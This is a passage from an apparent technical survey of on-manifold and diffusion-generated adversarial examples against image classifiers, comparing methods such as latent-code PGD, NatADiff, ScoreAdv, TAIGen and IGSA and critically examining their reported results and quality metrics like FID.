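3. Follow the gradient of the loss back through the classifier and the decoder, and adjust $\zeta$ in the direction that raises the loss.
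4. Set any entry of $\zeta$ that has strayed beyond $\eta$ back to the limit, and return to step 2. Stop when the classifier's answer changes, or after 40 rounds.

In symbols:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L(\theta, \mathrm{dec}_y(z+\zeta), y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta$$

This is projected gradient descent on the code instead of the pixels. The decoder keeps the images realistic, because the attacker can use only images that the decoder can generate. To preserve the label, Stutz and colleagues train a separate encoder and decoder for each class $y$, as the subscript indicates. A decoder trained only on fives should generate a five from any code.

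A decoder for class $y$ ensures that class $y$ could have produced the new image, but another label may be more probable where classes overlap. For example, FONTS contains the letters A to J rotated by up to 90 degrees in either direction, and an "H" on its side can look just like an "I" with serifs.

The problem gets much worse without a separate decoder for each class. Stutz and colleagues also trained a single generator on all classes and cut $\eta$ from 0.3 to 0.1 to compensate, but on EMNIST the attack still sometimes turned one character into another.

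An attacker can also search without a starting image. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The generator takes the desired class as an extra input. The search starts from a random code and minimises a sum of three terms. The first favours images that the target classifier gets wrong, the second keeps the code near its random start, and the third favours images that a separate classifier still assigns to the intended class. *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that an image the separate classifier recognises may not look realistic to people, so the method needs human judges.

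Five crowd workers labelled each image, and the paper took the majority label. It attacked two MNIST classifiers that have certified defences, meaning a proof that, for a known share of images, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) can cause an error. The search produced 1,000 misclassified images per digit for each classifier, and the workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% and 88.8% of them. For the digit "1" the shares were only 48.3% and 57.3%. The certificates remain valid because they cover only small changes to given images, and the generated digits lie outside that range.

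### Letters, characters, clothes and faces

Stutz and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Training / test images | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FONTS | letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces | 960,000 / 40,000 | known exactly |
| EMNIST | handwritten characters | 240,000 / 40,000 | learned |
| Fashion-MNIST | clothing | 60,000 / 10,000 | learned |
| CelebA | faces, labelled male or female | 182,000 / 20,000 | learned |

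FONTS needs no learned decoder, because the program that draws the letters is a differentiable decoder. The attack changes only the transformation settings, not the typeface or the letter. For the other datasets, they trained VAE-GANs, which combine an autoencoder with the discriminator of a generative adversarial network. The autoencoder learns to compress each image into ten numbers and rebuild it, and the discriminator pushes the rebuilt images to look real. They also trained VAE-GANs on FONTS to compare a learned manifold with the true one.

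Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each training-set size, to vary how well they generalised. They attacked 2,500 test images by changing the latent codes, with $\eta = 0.3$, and 1,000 by changing the pixels, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. These two limits are not comparable. Training the VAE-GANs pushes codes towards a standard normal distribution, so 0.3 is a modest step, about a third of a standard deviation. For pixels, 0.3 is about 77/255, nearly ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

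The attack found on-manifold adversarial examples in all four datasets, although they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. Its changes had a recognisable meaning, such as removing the tail of a handwritten "8" or the collar of a pullover, whereas the pixel attack added what looked like random noise.

### The angle at which pixel attacks leave the manifold

The distance test on FONTS used the known manifold, but on EMNIST Stutz and colleagues had to approximate it. They found each test image's 50 nearest neighbours in the data and treated the flat space spanned by their differences from the test image as a local patch of the manifold. They measured how far each attacked image lay from this patch. For the pixel attacks, the distance was about equal to the length of the perturbation, so the attack had moved the image almost perpendicularly away from it. The on-manifold examples lay much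 closer.

They also give a theoretical reason. A well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero everywhere on the manifold around $x$. If the loss doesn't change along the surface, its gradient has no component along the surface:

$$\langle \nabla L(x), v\rangle = 0 \quad\text{for every direction } v \text{ tangent to the manifold at } x$$

The gradient must therefore be perpendicular to the data manifold, so an attack that follows it will leave the manifold. This argument assumes that the classifier is correct throughout the neighbourhood, so it applies to the typical image but fails near an on-manifold error.

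The right angle between the perturbations and the manifold is weak evidence that attacks tend to leave the manifold, because almost any direction would be nearly perpendicular to it. A FONTS image has 784 pixels, but with the typeface fixed, only six transformation parameters can vary. A random perturbation would therefore have on average 6/784 of its squared length along the manifold, which corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees. In the EMNIST test, random noise would keep about 97% of its length outside a 50-dimensional patch. The measurements do show that gradient attacks on these ordinary networks have no special tendency to follow the manifold, but showing that they point away from it more strongly than chance would require a comparison with random noise.

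### Test error and the success of on-manifold attacks

The on-manifold search succeeded less often as the number of training images grew and test error fell. This relationship was strongest on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, which Stutz and colleagues attributed to generated images that were not close enough to the classifier's real mistakes. They saw the same pattern with multilayer perceptrons, two larger architectures (ResNet-13 and VGG), attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change, and attacks transferred from another network, although the transferred attacks often failed.

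They conclude that robustness on the manifold is "essentially generalization". This follows from the definition of an on-manifold adversarial example, regardless of the correlation. The correlation alone would be weak evidence, because it also appeared on CelebA, where most of the generated faces were unrealistic and probably lay outside the distribution. Better classifiers may simply be more robust to many kinds of change.

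The conclusion implies less about an adversary who searches than it seems to, because errors can be rare and still lie near many correctly classified images. Suppose that latent codes have ten independent standard normal entries and that a classifier fails whenever their sum exceeds a threshold, set so that it fails on 1% of random images. An attacker who can change each entry by 0.3 can raise the sum by 3, slightly less than one standard deviation, which is enough to cause an error from about 7.5% of the correctly classified images. If the test error falls to 0.1%, the attack success rate falls to about 1.5%, so the two rates fall together, as they did in the experiments.

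The ratio between them depends on the number of code entries. With 100 entries, the same step of 0.3 in each raises the sum by 30, or three standard deviations. A classifier with 1% test error then has an error within reach of about 75% of the images it classifies correctly. Madan and colleagues' networks for the two boxes failed in the same way. So more data should help against on-manifold attacks, but a low test error doesn't show that a model withstands them.

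### More data and pixel attacks

For a fixed architecture and training method, more training data made ordinarily trained networks generalise better but hardly changed the success of pixel attacks on them. Stutz and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that accurate models must be less robust.

A possible objection is that $\varepsilon = 0.3$ is so large that ordinary networks almost always fail. The success rate against the multilayer perceptrons stayed near 100% whatever the test error, so it could not have shown small improvements. Two of their checks partly answer this. On CelebA they also measured the average size of the perturbations, which has no such upper limit, and reached the same conclusion. They also used an attack by Carlini and Wagner that minimises the Euclidean size of the change. This attack succeeded less often, and its success rate did not depend on test error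 either.

The attack's success varied with test error only under adversarial training. This training also lowered accuracy, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to the extra task of learning noise patterns off the manifold. On FONTS, a ResNet-13 trained on attacked images needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of ordinary training.

### Latent attacks compared with pixel attacks

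In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) asked how much of neural networks' weakness to adversarial examples lies on the data manifold. They trained autoencoders that take the class label as an extra input, and ran projected gradient descent on the codes. The attack could change the 10 entries of an MNIST code by up to 1, and the 128 entries of a CIFAR-10 code by up to 0.1. For a harder dataset, photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories, they used results from *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* by Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020).

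The table gives accuracy on untouched images and robust accuracy under each attack. "Pixel" training is adversarial training at the usual perturbation limits (0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the ImageNet categories). "Latent" training uses attacked latent codes.

| Dataset | Training | Untouched | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
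| MNIST | pixel | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | latent | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| MNIST | both | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | pixel | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | latent | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |
| Ten ImageNet categories | ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Ten ImageNet categories | pixel | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
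| Ten ImageNet categories | latent | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Ten ImageNet categories | both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training against pixel attacks gives little protection against latent attacks, and training against latent attacks gives almost none against pixel attacks. Training on both protects against both, although on the photographs, training on latent attacks alone protects better against latent attacks.

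Xiao and colleagues also conclude that on-manifold attacks have higher attack rates than off-manifold attacks on both ordinary and robust models. The table's results for robust models support this. The evidence for ordinary models is mixed, since the pixel attack did more damage on MNIST and both attacks almost always succeeded on the ImageNet categories. The comparison also depends on the chosen limits, because a change of 0.1 in a code and a change of 8/255 in a pixel have no common unit.

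Another problem with the CIFAR-10 figures is that the autoencoder blurred its images when the attack changed the codes even slightly, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. A classifier trained on sharp images might fail on blurred ones without any adversarial search. To separate the two effects, we would need the classifier's accuracy on images that were encoded and decoded without changing their codes, which the comparison doesn't include.

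Lin and colleagues designed their dataset to avoid this confusion. They trained StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network, on 69,480 photographs and found the latent code that reproduced each photograph most closely. They then trained and tested their classifiers on the reproductions. Because every starting image is already an output of the generator, the accuracy on untouched images is the right baseline. The pixel-trained model's fall from 73.31% to 7.23% therefore comes from the adversarial search alone, and it is the best evidence from the three datasets that a robust model can fail on latent changes.

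Their claim that the manifold is exact holds only if we define the manifold as everything the generator can produce. The reproductions of real photographs may cover only part of it. They also used one generator for all ten categories, so the assumption that an image keeps its label depends on the small limit of 0.02 on the change to each entry of the latent code.

### Attacks along the main directions of variation

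Xiao and colleagues built another attack that needs no generator. For each class they compute the covariance matrix of the training images, which records how pixel values vary together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in pixel space, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance of the images in that direction. Images of a class spread widely along the leading eigenvectors and hardly at all along the trailing ones, so the space spanned by the leading ones serves as a flat approximation to the manifold. With $A_y$ for the matrix whose rows are the leading eigenvectors of class $y$, the attack is

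$$\max_{\|u\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; L(\theta,\, x + A_y^{\top}u,\, y)$$

The total change has Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$, so the true label is as unlikely to change as in an ordinary norm-bounded attack. But the method approximates the manifold more crudely, and a small step along a few hundred leading eigenvectors may not produce a realistic photograph.

In one experiment on CIFAR-10, an ordinary Wide-ResNet-28 kept 12% accuracy when the attack could use only the first 500 of the 3,072 eigenvectors, 22% when it could use only the last 500, and 5.27% when it could use all of them. The first 500 were therefore more damaging than the last 500, but neither group matched the full attack.

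The results for the adversarially trained network are harder to use. Under attacks restricted to 1,000 directions, its robust accuracy was 58.74% at one end of the spectrum and 66.43% at the other. The paper gives the lower figure for the trailing directions, which contradicts its own conclusion and is probably a slip. The network also reportedly keeps 73.22% accuracy under the full attack. A restricted attack of the same size has fewer options, so it should leave accuracy at least that high. Either the restricted attacks were larger or one of the figures is wrong, so these results don't show how badly robust models do in the leading directions.

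Xiao and colleagues support their reading with a model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud. The attacker maximises the negative log-likelihood of a point under its own class, which, apart from a constant, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

where $x_i$ and $\mu_i$ are the coordinates of the point and the class mean along eigenvector $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance in that direction. A step of fixed length raises this sum most where the variance is small, so norm-bounded attacks concentrate on directions in which the data barely vary. Adversarial training then makes the model treat these variances as larger than they are, by the factor

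$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\kappa\lambda_i}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{\kappa\lambda_i}}$$

where $\kappa$ is a penalty on the size of the attack. For $\kappa = 10$, the factor is 1.19 for a variance of 1 and 13.7 for a variance of 0.01. A latent attack behaves differently, because the decoder turns equal steps in the code into longer steps where the data vary more. If the data lie exactly in the leading directions, latent training inflates all of their variances by the same factor.

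They found the same tendency in attacked images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Images attacked against pixel-trained networks had larger variances in the trailing directions, while images attacked against latent-trained networks had larger variances in the leading directions. However, the theory's loss measures how improbable a point is for its class, and a point can be very improbable without being misclassified. The formulas are therefore better at explaining where each kind of attack pushes an image than at predicting how often a classifier will fail.

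### On-manifold adversarial training

If on-manifold errors are generalisation errors, training on them should improve accuracy on ordinary test images. Stutz and colleagues replace the inner attack of adversarial training with the latent one:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta} L(\theta, \mathrm{dec}_y(z+\zeta), y)\right]$$

where $z$ is the code of $x$. On FONTS this improved test accuracy considerably, especially when training images were few. The benefit survived when they replaced the true manifold with the learned one. It was smaller on EMNIST, and on Fashion-MNIST it largely disappeared. They recovered it on both by searching over shifts, shears, scales and rotations of the training images, which need no generator, and this worked better than applying the same transformations at random.

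Elsewhere, the effect of latent training on accuracy varied with the generator. With StyleGAN, Lin and colleagues raised accuracy from 74.72% to 78.10%, and to 80.77% with a single-step attack. These models also did better on the original photographs, at 73.88% and 79.15% against 67.21% for the ordinary model. But the ordinary model had trained only on reproductions, and one trained on the photographs might have matched them. With the blurry autoencoder of Xiao and colleagues, latent training cut accuracy from 91.80% to 78.93% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.26% to 45.21% on CIFAR-100. Their eigenvector method uses no decoder, so it adds no blur. Training on attacks along the first 100 directions gave their best accuracy on CIFAR-10, 96.17%, but it didn't make the networks robust.

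Label errors also harm training. When Stutz and colleagues used a single generator for all classes, on-manifold training gave slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training, because too many of the attacked images no longer belonged to their labeled class.

The quality of the generator matters much less when the task is to detect AI-generated images. Every image the generator produces is AI-generated, however strange it looks, so the support and label conditions hold automatically. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) trains detectors on latent attacks and finds that this improves their performance on unfamiliar generators far more than training on pixel attacks.

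### The cost of an imperfect generator

For other tasks, a latent attack inherits the faults of its generator. The clearest case is CelebA, where the unrealistic faces also reduced the gain from on-manifold training. The attack is meant to find mistakes on images within the data distribution, but a classifier that mislabels such a face may be failing on an image the distribution would never produce. The problem also appears on FONTS, where the true manifold is available for comparison. The attack through the learned decoder produced a misshapen "A" that no allowed transformation of any typeface would give.

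A generator can also be too narrow. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that a search confined to codes with $k$ entries can reach only a surface of at most $k$ dimensions, and misses every error elsewhere. It instead adds the difference between two generated images to the original photograph, which preserves the photograph's detail and roughly doubles the dimensions of the search. But the generator generally could not have produced the sum, so the attack loses the guarantee of realism that the decoder was supposed to provide.

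Better generators reduce both faults, and recent attacks use much larger generators. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), for example, searches the codes of an autoencoder taken from a pretrained diffusion model. Such autoencoders are usually trained to compress all kinds of images, so they can reproduce a photograph well but can also generate many images outside the classifier's training distribution.

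## Natural-looking attacks made with diffusion models

Many attackers now use diffusion models, which make more realistic images than the autoencoders and generative adversarial networks used in earlier attacks. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists eighteen papers that use diffusion models to attack image classifiers.

### How a diffusion model turns noise into an image

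Training starts by spoiling real images. The trainer takes an image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ grows, so the last $x_t$ is almost pure noise. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ is trained to predict the noise in $x_t$. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of up to a thousand steps. Stable Diffusion and similar systems do all of this on an autoencoder's compressed codes, then decode the result into an image.

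The predicted noise also gives a direction in the space of images:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) = -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Removing the noise that a diffusion model predicts moves the picture towards more probable images. To get a picture of a particular class, the model predicts the noise once with the class name and once without it, and exaggerates the difference.

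### Two ways of steering towards errors

One way is to add the attacked classifier's gradient during denoising. By Bayes' rule, the direction towards images that the classifier would give a wrong label $\tilde y$ is a sum of two terms:

$$\nabla \log p(x_t\mid\tilde y) = \nabla\log p(x_t) + \nabla\log p(\tilde y\mid x_t)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term and the classifier supplies the second. The diffusion model is instructed to generate the true class, so the attacker hopes to get, for example, a burger that the classifier labels "banana". An earlier attack, AdvDiff, works this way and also uses the classifier to improve the starting noise. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) does the same, adjusting the noise over several rounds, and can also copy the most important regions of a reference photograph into the image so that the result resembles the photograph.

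Following an ordinary classifier's gradient tends to lead to the nearest error, which is usually a small pixel change. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) compared images generated with and without this gradient and found that they differed by a small perturbation, so the diffusion model had in effect produced a pixel attack. The paper's method averages the classifier's output over rotated, shifted and cropped copies of the image, because fragile pixel patterns rarely survive these changes. It also steers the diffusion model toward images that contain elements of both the true class and the wrong one, because classifiers often rely on context. For example, a network that associates sharks with the sea may fail on a shark lying on sand.

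The other way starts from a real photograph. The attacker runs a deterministic version of the denoising process backwards to find the noise from which the model would regenerate the photograph, then optimises this noise until the regenerated picture fools the classifier. This is the encode-perturb-decode scheme of Stutz and colleagues, with the noise as a much larger code. The code has as many entries as the image, or as its compressed version in Stable Diffusion, so the pictures it can produce aren't confined to a thin surface, as they are with a ten-number code. This also restricts the attacker less, because almost any picture can be produced from some code. Two attacks of this type, DiffAttack and ACA, appear in the comparisons below.

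*TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines parts of both. It adds noise to a real photograph, then denoises it, using the classifier's gradient to change the partly denoised image during a short interval of steps (20 out of 100 on ImageNet).

### Results against robust models

The table covers attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far a set of images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. PGD is projected gradient descent on the pixels.

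| Attack | Source of the gradients | Robust model attacked | Success | Comparison attacks | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatADiff | ResNet-50 | ResNet | 65.3% | ACA 49.8%, PGD 4.9% | 51.4 |
| NatADiff | ResNet-50 | Inception | 66.8% | ACA 53.1%, PGD 8.1% | 51.4 |
| ScoreAdv | Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 | 57.6% | AdvDiff 56.1%, PGD 30.8% | 44.9 |
| ScoreAdv | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 48.1% | AdvDiff 44.9%, PGD 19.0% | 44.9 |
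| TAIGen | robust WideResNet-50-2 | ResNet-50 (2020) | 57.2% | none | none |
| TAIGen | robust WideResNet-50-2 | ResNet-50 (2019) | 57.4% | none | none |
| TAIGen | robust WideResNet-50-2 | WideResNet-50-2 | 54.1% | none | none |
| TAIGen | robust WideResNet-50-2 | ViT-B | 49.2% | none | none |

The two robust models in the first four rows date from 2018. Results on them, like those on the two models that Song and colleagues fooled with edited photographs, are weak evidence about today's robust models. Even so, NatADiff fooled the models in those rows far more often than pixel attacks did. Only 3.0% and 5.8% of ordinary photographs fooled them, and PGD images made against ResNet-50 barely raised those rates.

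Part of NatADiff's success probably doesn't come from steering. In the same comparison, Collins and colleagues ran AdvDiff with random wrong labels, using gradients from three different networks. With each network's gradients, AdvDiff's pictures fooled every other network, including the two robust ones, between 26% and 40% of the time. Transfer rates usually depend on how similar the two networks are, as PGD's do. Such even rates suggest that classifiers fail on roughly a third of the pictures even when the gradient contributes little, perhaps because the diffusion model drew the object badly or drew something else. The main comparison doesn't include pictures generated from the same class names without steering. If the rate for these is near a third, steering accounts for about half of the 65%.

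TAIGen provides the best test of the three because its targets are adversarially trained models from 2019 to 2022. About half of its attacks on these models succeed, compared with 96.1% on an ordinary ResNet-50, so robust training helps considerably. It isn't clear whether the success rates count only images that the model first classified correctly or every wrong answer. The robust ResNet-50 of 2020 has 64.02% accuracy on untouched images and a 57.2% attack success rate. In the first case, the attack is strong. In the second, 36 of the 57 points are errors the model makes without the attack, and across the four models the attack adds only 18 to 23 points. Roy and colleagues don't report a norm-bounded attack on the same models, which would have helped put these rates in proportion.

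Roy and colleagues label the attack $\varepsilon = 4/255$, the usual limit for ImageNet, but they apply this limit to partly denoised images. The final images go through further denoising and probably exceed the limit. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the average squared difference between two images on a logarithmic scale, and an image that stays within 4/255 of the original must have a PSNR of at least 36 decibels. The highest value they report is 32.2, for faces that went through the diffusion model with no attack. They give no PSNR table for ImageNet, but the same noising and denoising would have to reproduce the originals far more closely there to reach 36.

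Models trained to resist changes inside a perturbation ball can still fail on realistic images outside it. The evidence for this is fairly good, but it is much less certain how often the attack causes the failure.

### Results against ordinary models

Diffusion attacks have little trouble with the network that supplies the gradients, and neither do pixel attacks. The papers therefore emphasise transfer to other networks. Huang and Tang attacked ten ordinary ImageNet classifiers, taking the gradients from four of them:

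| Source network | ScoreAdv on the source | ScoreAdv on the other nine | AdvDiff on the other nine | PGD on the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 51.2% | 49.7% | 23.8% |
| VGG19 | 100.0% | 50.9% | 43.7% | 20.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 93.4% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 18.9% |
| ViT-B | 88.7% | 57.3% | 50.3% | 25.0% |

They also attacked face-recognition models, using gradients that pull the picture towards a photograph of a chosen person. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of face photographs, images made against one model fooled a second, FaceNet, 83.9% of the time, compared with 26.3% for the best competing attack. But a picture pulled towards someone's face may end up looking like that person, in which case the match is not an error.

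Collins and colleagues report that NatADiff succeeds more than 99% of the time on each source network when the wrong class is similar to the true one. Averaged over nine networks, including the source and the two robust models, the rate is 67% to 70%, compared with 52% to 53% for ACA. Images made against other networks fooled ViT-H, the largest network, least often, at about 45%. Huang and Tang found far lower rates when they ran NatADiff. Images made against ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 only 18.7% of the time, while Collins and colleagues report 60.1% or 68.3%, depending on how they chose the wrong class. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, because Huang and Tang count an attack as successful only if it produces a chosen wrong label, while Collins and colleagues accept any wrong answer.

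If any wrong answer counts as a success, so do errors caused by damaged images. When Collins and colleagues attacked ViT-H using random wrong labels as targets, the average success rate rose to 73.2%, their highest, but FID rose to 88.0 and the images contained visible artefacts. They acknowledge that the artefacts inflated the success rate.

TAIGen shows a similar pattern. With gradients from ResNet-34, it fooled that network 68.8% of the time, but it fooled ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet, two small networks whose gradients it never used, 94.2% and 96.4% of the time. PGD fooled its source network 100% of the time and the others about half the time. Roy and colleagues suggest that their masks preserve some of the features the source network relies on. A simpler explanation is that noising and denoising damage the picture, and weak networks misclassify damaged pictures more often, whatever the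 damage. The paper's CIFAR-10 results also suggest this. One classifier has 95.53% accuracy on the dataset but 84.76% in the column for clean images, apparently because the diffusion model had processed those images without an attack.

### IGSA: a pixel attack designed for high likelihood

In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that blurring, compression or rotation often stops adversarial examples from working but doesn't change classifiers' answers on ordinary photographs. They conjecture that inputs with higher likelihood under the data distribution withstand these changes better, and design an attack, IGSA, to find such inputs without a generator.

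In each round, IGSA samples small random disturbances around the current image and pushes each one in the direction that most weakens the attack. It then changes the image so that the attack succeeds even under these disturbances. The total change stays within 16/255 per pixel value on ImageNet, so IGSA is norm-bounded, though its limit is four times the usual one.

The argument that this raises likelihood rests on an identity for averages over a small ball around the image:

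$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla C\cdot\nabla p\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[p\;\mathrm{tr}\,H(C)\right]$$

Here $C$ is the loss that the attacker minimises, $p$ is the density of the data, and $\mathrm{tr}\,H(C)$ measures how sharply the loss curves. Zhang and colleagues show that IGSA tends to lower this curvature, and by the identity this increases the product on the left. They conclude that the attack moves towards regions where the data is denser.

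The argument has two faults. First, its sign is wrong. The attacker moves against the gradient of $C$, so when that gradient points the same way as the gradient of the density $p$, each step lowers the density. Second, the proof drops a boundary term because $p$ hardly changes across a small ball, but that term is as large as the one the proof keeps. If $p$ were constant across the ball, its gradient would be zero and so would the left side, while the right side could take any value.

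The experimental support is an energy score, which researchers use to flag inputs from outside the training distribution. On CIFAR-10, IGSA's images scored about the same as clean ones, while other attacks' images scored much lower. But the energy score is computed from the classifier's outputs and rises when the classifier gives any label a high score. An attack that raises a wrong label's score can therefore raise the energy score without making the image more probable.

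IGSA's results on two adversarially trained ImageNet models don't depend on this argument. The table shows how often each attack caused any error and how often it produced a label chosen in advance. The three attacks other than IGSA are pixel attacks with the same limit of 16/255.

| Attack | ResNet-50: any error | ResNet-50: chosen label | ViT: any error | ViT: chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
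| IGSA | 91.75% | 27.30% | 90.94% | 23.90% |
| PGN | 96.38% | 14.60% | 69.56% | 4.00% |
| TIM | 94.01% | 18.60% | 62.52% | 2.90% |
| DTA | 69.72% | 4.60% | 81.89% | 11.20% |

IGSA is clearly better at producing a chosen label, but PGN and TIM beat it on ResNet-50 when any wrong label counts. Attacks that aren't claimed to produce high-likelihood images also have success rates above 90% on ResNet-50, so a perturbation budget of 16/255 is enough to break that model. The results are evidence that IGSA is an effective norm-bounded attack, but they don't show that robust models fail inside the data distribution.

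### What the quality scores measure

Papers on diffusion attacks mainly use two types of score as evidence that their images look natural. Quality scores compare a whole set of images with real ones, and similarity scores compare each attacked image with its original.

FID is the usual quality score. It passes every image through an Inception-v3 classifier and records 2,048 internal activations for each. It then summarises the real images by their mean activations $\mu_r$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_r$, does the same for the generated images with $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$, and computes

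$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

FID does not measure the quality of individual images. If 1% of an otherwise perfect set consists of nonsense whose activations lie at a distance $d$ from the mean, the mean moves by $d/100$, which adds only $d^2/10{,}000$ to the first term. The covariance term dilutes the nonsense too. The FID can therefore be low even if an attack succeeds mainly on its worst images. An FID of zero means only that the two sets' activations have the same mean and covariance.

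Real images can also score badly. In the comparison by Collins and colleagues, the unmodified photographs had an FID of 58.0, while AdvDiff's generated images had 48.9 and NatADiff's had 51.4. If FID measured naturalness, the photographs would be less natural than the attacks. The likely causes are the choice of photographs and the size of the sets. Estimating a covariance matrix over 2,048 activations well takes many more than 2,048 images, and NatADiff's sets contain 2,000, partly because each image takes about 103 seconds to make.

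FID also depends on a neural network that adversarial examples can fool. Huang and Tang report an FID of 72.7 for PGD images and 44.9 for their own. PGD is designed to disturb a classifier's activations, so its images may score worse partly because they disturb the network FID uses, and not because they look unnatural. Roy and colleagues report FIDs below 1 for faces, but values from different papers can't be compared because the papers use different images and reference sets.

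Collins and colleagues also measure the distance to ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs that classifiers get wrong, and conclude that NatADiff's images resemble natural errors more closely than AdvDiff's. With ResNet-50 as the source, this holds for random wrong labels (77.3 against AdvDiff's 92.4, where lower is closer) but not for similar ones (95.9 against 92.7), and only the version with similar labels has the good quality scores. DiffAttack and ACA, at 76.8 and 77.9, are about as close as the better NatADiff version. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the photographs that DiffAttack and ACA start from, but those photographs are farther from ImageNet-A, at 94.7.

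Similarity scores such as PSNR, SSIM (which compares local structure) and LPIPS (which compares the activations of a neural network) measure how much an attack has changed the original image. But even a small change can move an image out of the data distribution, as ordinary pixel attacks do. In the ScoreAdv comparison, the pixel attack S²I-FGSM has an SSIM of 0.830, and ScoreAdv has 0.832. Similarity scores also don't apply when an attack generates an image from scratch, because there is no original to compare it with.

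The direct way to find out whether an image looks natural is to ask people. Crowd workers rated the generated digits described earlier, but neither Huang and Tang nor Roy and colleagues report such ratings.

### Whether the images are in the distribution

In theory, steering with a classifier's gradient shouldn't take an image out of the distribution. The ideal version would sample images from a density proportional to

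$$p(x)\,p(\tilde y\mid x)^s$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the steering. A classifier with the usual softmax output gives every label some positive probability, so the product is zero exactly where $p(x)$ is zero. Steering would make some images more common and others rarer, but it would never produce an image that the data distribution could not. This is an attractive property, since a pixel attack has nothing similar to keep it in the support.

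Actual attacks fall short of this ideal because adding the gradient at each denoising step doesn't sample from the product. Collins and colleagues point out that ordinary guidance toward a chosen class doesn't either. A strong gradient can push the partly denoised image into regions where the diffusion model had no training data and predicts the noise badly. Collins and colleagues address this by repeatedly adding noise back and denoising again, which improves the images but comes with no guarantees.

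The diffusion model and the classifier may be trained on different distributions. NatADiff uses Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned web images, while the classifiers were trained on ImageNet. A picture can therefore be ordinary for the web but unlike anything in ImageNet. ScoreAdv uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which is a better match.

A synthetic dataset would allow a direct test of how often steering a diffusion model keeps its images within the support of the data distribution. Someone could train a diffusion model on the FONTS letters, steer it towards a classifier's errors, and measure the share of generated letters that closely match a letter made with the permitted shifts and rotations. This test would not show whether the labels are correct. For example, when an attack asks for a burger with elements of a banana, some of the pictures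 may simply show bananas.

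## Why misclassified inputs lie close to ordinary ones

Searches over camera positions, latent codes and diffusion noise all found errors close to inputs that the model classified correctly. Nearby errors are unsurprising in a model that fails on a quarter of its test images, as some of the rendered-scene networks did. They are harder to explain in models that almost never fail, such as Madan and colleagues' networks for the two boxes. Several groups have proposed a geometric explanation, in which a set of errors in a high-dimensional space can have a tiny total probability and still lie close to almost every point.

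### The concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a revised version of *Adversarial Spheres*, tested the idea on data whose distribution they knew exactly. Half the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and half over a sphere of radius 1.3, both centred at the origin. The classifier has to predict which sphere a point came from. A threshold of 1.15 on the point's distance from the origin separates the two spheres perfectly.

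"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units in the ordinary way on 50 million points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The network then correctly classified all 20 million fresh test points, 10 million from each sphere, so its true error rate is very probably below one in six million.

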